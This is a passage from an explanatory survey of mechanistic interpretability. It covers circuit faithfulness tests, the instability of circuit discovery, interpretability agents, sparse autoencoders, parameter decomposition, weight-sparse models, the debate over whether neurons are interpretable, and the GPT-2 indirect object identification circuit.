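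The misranking rates may make faithfulness look worse than it is. The researchers measured agreement using activations from other prompts, which puts the other two replacements at a disadvantage. The two scores also measure different things. Suppose a network gives two answers probabilities of 55% and 45%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.007 from the network but picks the other answer. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% picks the network's answer but has a much larger divergence of 0.69. It isn't obvious that the first circuit is the worse explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement tests a circuit's behaviour and not whether it is the real mechanism.

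### Explanations of untrained networks

Researchers can also test a method on a network that has no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for chance.

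The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. A probe trained on this network's activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Even random weights give each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. The probe is detecting information that was already in the text rather than anything the network learned.

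The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random versions of itself as well as with guessing:

    p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)
        / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a comparison with 100 random versions of BERT, probes for positive reviews beat guessing at every layer but were not significantly better on the trained network at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better on the trained network only in the middle layers.

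Another test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The probes explained about 45% of the variance using the trained embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in its embeddings.

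Passing this test shows that training made a difference, but not that an explanation is correct. The paper also suggests closer comparisons, such as randomising one layer at a time or using a partly trained copy of the network.

### Circuits that change with the examples

A discovered circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on three language models and repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges the two circuits shared divided by the number of edges in either. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80.

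One cause is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Even when the researchers measured it exactly, by patching, its standard deviation was often about half its mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean. Because a cut-off determines which edges are included, small differences in the average score can change the circuit. The circuit also depends on the analyst's settings. On one task, changing how activations were replaced and scores were combined produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.09.

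Some of this instability probably comes from looking at poor circuits. In one model, the circuits found for the task with names had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the whole model on at least 69% of prompts.

Other studies disagree about the effect of paraphrasing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied how GPT-2 Small chooses between singular and plural verbs, and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an overlap of 75% after rewording an instruction, compared with 65–70% for circuits found from two halves of the same data. The results may differ because the first study changed the structure of the sentence the model had to process, while the second only reworded a request. In *Query Circuits* (2025), EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit for one prompt, but circuits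 found from paraphrases of that prompt worked.

Circuits with different edges can do the same job, so running a circuit found with one phrasing on prompts with another is a better test than measuring edge overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked that its tests of this kind could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of the networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly distinguished the rules.

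Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8, though their own average was 0.56. They also want researchers to report how much the circuit depends on their settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Anani and colleagues go further and prove that small changes to the examples would leave their circuits unchanged. These measures make a result more reproducible, but a reproducible result can still be wrong if the method makes the same mistake every time.

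### AI agents as analysts

Automated discovery produces a list of edges, but someone still has to work out what each component does. Several studies in 2026 gave this job to AI agents, which are language models that can plan experiments, run them and revise their conclusions.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. It could patch activations, see which tokens attention heads attended to, and convert intermediate activations into predictions of the next word. For each component it ran about 14 experiments and wrote a description, and another model judged whether the description matched the one in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. This suggests that either the agent's own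 experiments added little or the grading couldn't detect what they added.

An agent's agreement with published explanations is weak evidence that it worked them out itself, because its underlying model may have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the findings for at least one of the tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial clues. The published explanations can also be wrong. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them, so grading against the paper would have penalised the agent for a correct result. Haklay and colleagues propose instead testing whether components that supposedly have the same role are interchangeable in the network,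 which doesn't require a human-written explanation for comparison.

Planted circuits avoid both problems. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 InterpBench circuits, which have 163 components in total. The agents had to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its role, and work out what the whole circuit does.

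| Model | Correct category | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

The descriptions are the most informative measure. An agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44% of the time, and the agents might have guessed each circuit's task from the example inputs and outputs they saw, without studying its components. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but failed more often at testing them, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run, or never reached a conclusion.

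Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the feature that best represents a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agents had to choose from about 131,000 features, which are directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They could write texts and see which features responded. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that human experts had selected.

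Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts (92.9 for the best agent, against 98.9 for the experts). The gap was much wider on a second test, in which the researchers amplified the chosen feature and measured how much more the model's output expressed the concept (31.5 against 57.8). The agents could only measure how features responded to texts, so they couldn't directly check this effect before choosing. They also often misread their measurements.

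## Which parts to divide a large network into

Automated circuit searches usually treat each attention head and each MLP layer as one unit, so they can't find anything smaller. In the network that adds modulo 113, the useful parts were ten directions in the space of neuron activations. An analyst who studied only whole layers would have learned that the MLP layer matters, but nothing about angles. In a large language model, nobody knows in advance which parts will make sense. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) therefore describes finding the correct components as the first step of reverse engineering.

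Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are part of the architecture and can be identified without further training. But many of them seem to respond to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, and because of it, much of the field looked for other components.

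### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether an image contains a cat, a car or a tree. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

    cat:  (1, 0)
    car:  (−0.5, 0.87)
    tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products.

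| Present in the image | Stored numbers | Cat score | Car score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative scores with zero, it perfectly recovers any feature that occurs alone. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out completely. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 1% of the images that contain any of these features contain more than one.

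An analyst who looked at the two stored numbers separately would find that the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Neither number has a simple meaning, although the network represents three simple features. More features can share the same space, but they become easier to confuse with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could represent five concepts, in which case "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". A space with hundreds of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and features stored along those directions barely interfere with each other.

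### Learned dictionaries of features

If a network stores features in this way, an analyst has to find the directions without knowing the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to do this from a large collection of recorded activations. It describes each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

    strength of feature i:  fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)
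    reconstruction:         x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b
    loss:                   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

Here eᵢ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature i, and dᵢ is the direction, of fixed length, that it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them at a time.

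The penalty favours the right directions in the example with three features. A dictionary with the directions for cat, car and tree can describe the point for "car" with one feature of strength 1. A dictionary whose directions lie along the two stored numbers needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. But the penalty also makes every strength slightly too small, so some versions drop it and keep only the few largest strengths.

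The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the 131,000 features that AI agents searched in SAEScientist-Bench came from dictionaries of this kind.

A sparse autoencoder uses a small number of active features to describe the activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't show how the network computes them. A transcoder also uses a small number of active features, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The analyst can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of several layers. Attention needs a different design because it moves information between positions. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced the attention in GPT-2 with separate transcoders for the information that determines which positions a head attends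 to and the information that the head copies. The transcoders for the first kind of information typically used 10 to 20 features for each token (a word or part of a word).

These replacements make the network less capable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 would have with about 10% of its training compute.

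The number of features also depends on dictionary size. With a larger dictionary, training can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary could in principle have a separate feature for every training example, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly but would explain nothing. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all the extra features. Further checks indicated that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

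The connections between features would be hard to interpret even with a perfect dictionary. In the example above, if one layer writes "cat" along its direction and a later layer reads "car" along its own, the connection between them has a strength of −0.5, even if cats are irrelevant to what the later layer computes. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work at Anthropic found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

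Dictionaries also assume that a direction means the same thing at any strength, and that the meanings of two directions combine when a network adds them. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also found two directions that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated third. These results show that a direction's effect at one strength may not predict its effect at another strength or when combined with another direction. But Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so the results don't show whether a model's own features do too.

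### Decomposing the weights

A dictionary approximates a network using different components, so it doesn't identify which of the network's weights perform a computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

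Consider a layer that has two inputs, two outputs and this table of weights:

    [3  1]   [2  2]   [ 1 −1]
    [1  3] = [2  2] + [−1  1]

The first piece responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. On the input (1, 1), the first piece gives the whole output, (4, 4), and the second contributes nothing. On (1, −1), the first contributes nothing. If the layer received only these two inputs, this would be a good way to divide it.

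If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, splitting the table into its two columns would be better, because each input would need only one piece. The best decomposition therefore depends on which inputs the network receives as well as on its weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible. To decide which pieces an input needs, it estimates each piece's effect from the gradient of the output. It then keeps a fixed number of the most important pieces and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

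APD was expensive because every piece was as large as the whole network. It also required the analyst to choose in advance how many pieces an input should need, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Each of their pieces belongs to a single table of weights, responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output, like the pieces in the example. A small trained network predicts the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Leaving out a secondary term, the loss is

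    squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces
      + β₁ × change in the output after random partial ablation
      + β₂ × sum of gᵖ over all the pieces

where p is a positive constant. For the ablation, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can lose any part of its strength. The last term pushes every importance towards 0, and the middle term pushes back if the network needs the piece.

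Random ablation detects pieces that cancel each other out, because removing different amounts of each changes the output even though removing both completely does not. The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms in every small network it was tested on, including two that APD could hardly handle.

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues works on a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations among the pieces that the method rates as unimportant. It also penalises pieces for being important on many inputs, because a single piece could otherwise combine two unrelated jobs. The researchers allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these had some importance at each position in a text. In other runs, the researchers increased the number of available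 pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the method avoids feature splitting.

Some of the pieces revealed structure that a search over attention heads would have missed. One of the model's heads mostly attends to the previous token, but several others also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that spans all of these heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

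This again makes the model less capable. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place, and how much of its original training compute would have given the same performance.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
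| Only the pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is similar to the 10% for GPT-4, even though this method replaced nearly all of the model and the GPT-4 experiment replaced the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough, though, because the models differ so much in size. An adversary can also still find combinations of pieces labelled unimportant that change the output a lot when ablated. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Perfect resistance may not be a sensible goal, since a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise that the model never encounters in normal use.

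Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders. With each method's usual training, their pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods towards the same goals, although the transcoders did worse when tested on a goal they hadn't been trained for. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. The researchers measured this by asking a language model to pick out the one text in a group that did not activate a given piece or feature.

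### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left each neuron with few connections and discouraged spreading a concept over many neurons.

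They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the activation of each part outside the circuit with that part's average. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing the circuits severely harmed performance on the task, which showed that they were also necessary.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

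1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuit has nine connections. Its two neurons and the parts of the attention head it uses have 41 in total, so most of their connections play no role in this task.

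Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Nobody had looked for this failure before, so predicting it correctly is good evidence for the explanation. The same failure in ordinary models suggests that they may use a similar method.

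Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and may never match the most capable models. Gao and colleagues, who do not expect them to, therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators that convert activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

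A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the task was to complete a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model has no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The equivalent circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 parts.

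Some parts also changed roles when the rest of the network was missing. For example, one part distinguished questions from statements in the isolated circuit but not in the full model. The replication replaced missing activations with zeros rather than averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. The problem comes from the search rather than from sparse training. It doesn't affect the successful prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues tested that prediction on the complete model.

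### The return to neurons

All three approaches assume that a network's own neurons are poor components. In 2023 the evidence for this seemed good. Anthropic's raters could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron in a small language model, and an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But when Arora, Wu and colleagues looked at what neurons do within circuits, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders.

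In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. "Zoom In", which Cammarata co-wrote, had shown a car feature in InceptionV1 apparently spreading over a group of dog neurons, and had assumed that later neurons recombined those signals to recover the car. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does so. Most neurons in InceptionV1's last layer did look incoherent, but changes to the architecture made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in model size or the amount of training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

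Cammarata attributes the seemingly unrelated jobs of many neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

The argument has prompted several surveys of neurons in language models. They address three easily confused questions: whether people can describe what a neuron does, whether only a few neurons matter at a time, and whether anyone understands the computation as a whole.

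### Whether a neuron can be described

In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of that list. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

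These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A stricter judge might count these as separate jobs. Counting poles also makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns against relying on any single score.

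In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions more directly on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents described each neuron, and a language model used the description to distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

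Random text is an easy comparison, because nearly any description of the right topic would distinguish texts that activate a Colorado neuron from texts about cooking or software. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the real values would have repaired, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what matters about strong activations.

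Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

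That figure measures something narrower than the 90% estimate does. A neuron could contribute to unrelated computations on different occasions without ever contributing two concepts at once.

All these results also depend on the texts researchers sampled. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, which matters because researchers most want to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

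### How many neurons matter at once

Even if a model's neurons are easy to describe, the model might need most of them to process each token. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest neuron activations and setting the rest to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts had a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping the strongest 320, or about 8%, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

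A 2.9% rise may be more serious than it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute, although the relationship could be quite different in a larger model. The test also left one expert untouched because it processes every token. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert, the share of active neurons that the model kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12%.

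The same study measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

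| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons that contribute or their number. The share indicates how selective the neurons are. The number matters more to an analyst, who has to account for each one.

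The neurons in mixtures of experts may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

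This is consistent with Cammarata's estimate that most poles have one main job, because a model can need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each has a clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

### Whether the computation is understood

Describing each part well isn't enough to explain a network. Most neurons in the modular-addition network follow a single frequency, but explaining how the network adds also requires the weights that combine them. Researchers understand this network fairly well even though each answer depends on many neurons at once, so an explanation doesn't always need to involve only a few parts.

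In a large model, neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, four layers, each with 3,072 neurons, share a stream of 768 dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The 2026 study of parameter decomposition, which Linsefors co-wrote, also found fewer pieces in use in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. This would be unexpected if the layers performed more computations than they have neurons.

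If Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons could still be hard to interpret even if Cammarata is correct about the neurons themselves. Two neurons with clear meanings may appear connected only because their directions in the residual stream overlap, the kind of interference that Turner and colleagues study. An analyst would still have to work out which connections the model uses.

The evidence on how models recall facts is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. So an analyst may be able to follow the steps of a computation even when it is spread over many neurons.

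Any such account would still need testing as a whole. One of the developers of parameter decomposition, commenting on the replication of the sparse-circuit results, suspected that recent research on neurons might have a similar problem but had not checked. If researchers can choose which of many components to delete, they can find a set whose effects happen to cancel, and the few that remain will seem to explain the behaviour. This is less likely to affect the results of Tigges and colleagues, because they kept the strongest activations instead of searching for a set that worked. But they removed all the weak activations together, so removing random subsets of them, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, would be a stricter test.

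## Mechanisms found in language models

A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, and nobody specifies how it should do any of them. To reverse engineer a model, researchers usually choose a narrow behaviour, write many prompts that call for it, and look for the components that produce it. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something.

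### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small does this task. They started from the logits and used path patching to find the attention heads that affected them directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

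1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the word before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads attend to "went", using the record from step 1, and produce a similar signal.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal. This makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
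4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", now attend mainly to "Mary". They copy the name they attend to, which raises its logit.

The signal mostly encodes the position of the first "John", not the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in signals from sentences where the name was in a different position, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. Patching in signals from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than a tenth of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

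The circuit also contains two kinds of head that a programmer would probably not have included. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong. Backup name movers normally do something else, but copy the right name when the ordinary name movers are removed. Ablating all three ordinary name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%.

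The circuit has 26 attention heads of seven kinds. On average, the full model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and the right name gets the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The circuit alone achieves a difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's. The researchers left the MLP layers intact, so this test covers only the attention heads.

A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their performance. If the circuit is complete, the removal should affect both equally. It usually did, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

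The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without studying the circuit.

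### Later tests of the same circuit

The 87% figure depends heavily on the measurement method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. This matches the original hypothesis more closely, but the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

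Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Adding up each set before dividing gives 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still disagree with the model on many prompts.

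Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to the name circuit. They tested whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often, whether the rest of the network retains any information about the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. The name circuit failed all three tests, while circuits compiled from programs passed them all. Its failure on the first test is not surprising, since a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's preference will usually do worse than the model. Shi and colleagues also stress that the circuits researchers have found in trained models are far from random collections of components.

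The circuit can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sentences that mention both names more than once, where a method that looks for the repeated name should fail.

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
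| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the full model because of how it was tested. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so the researchers' ablation removed these heads' signals about "Mary" and left only "John" to suppress. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all of the original heads again, with some additional connections.

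A related problem is that the circuit often fails to reproduce the model's errors on ordinary sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 such errors from 100,000 prompts. The circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of the prompts it got wrong. On the rest, the circuit gave the right answer. The model's errors are so rare that this mismatch barely affects an average score.

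Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of a new set of errors, up from 14.2%, and still agreed with the model on 98.9% of correct answers. Random additions of the same kind typically raised the figure only to about 29%. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, which the original explanation doesn't mention. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors disappeared. The choice between Mary and John therefore depends partly on what John is giving away, though nobody knows yet which property of the object matters.

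These tests support the roles of the main heads better than they support the claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which uses sparse autoencoders, largely agrees with the original account but finds that the mechanism differs somewhat depending on which name comes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes one of these differences. When the recipient's name comes second, as in "John and Mary", several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a name mover uses that mark to find it.

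### Waves and heuristics in arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison with the small network that adds modulo 113. Researchers have found waves in language models too, even though these models have to do ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around, and learn from text in which numbers appear as strings of decimal digits.

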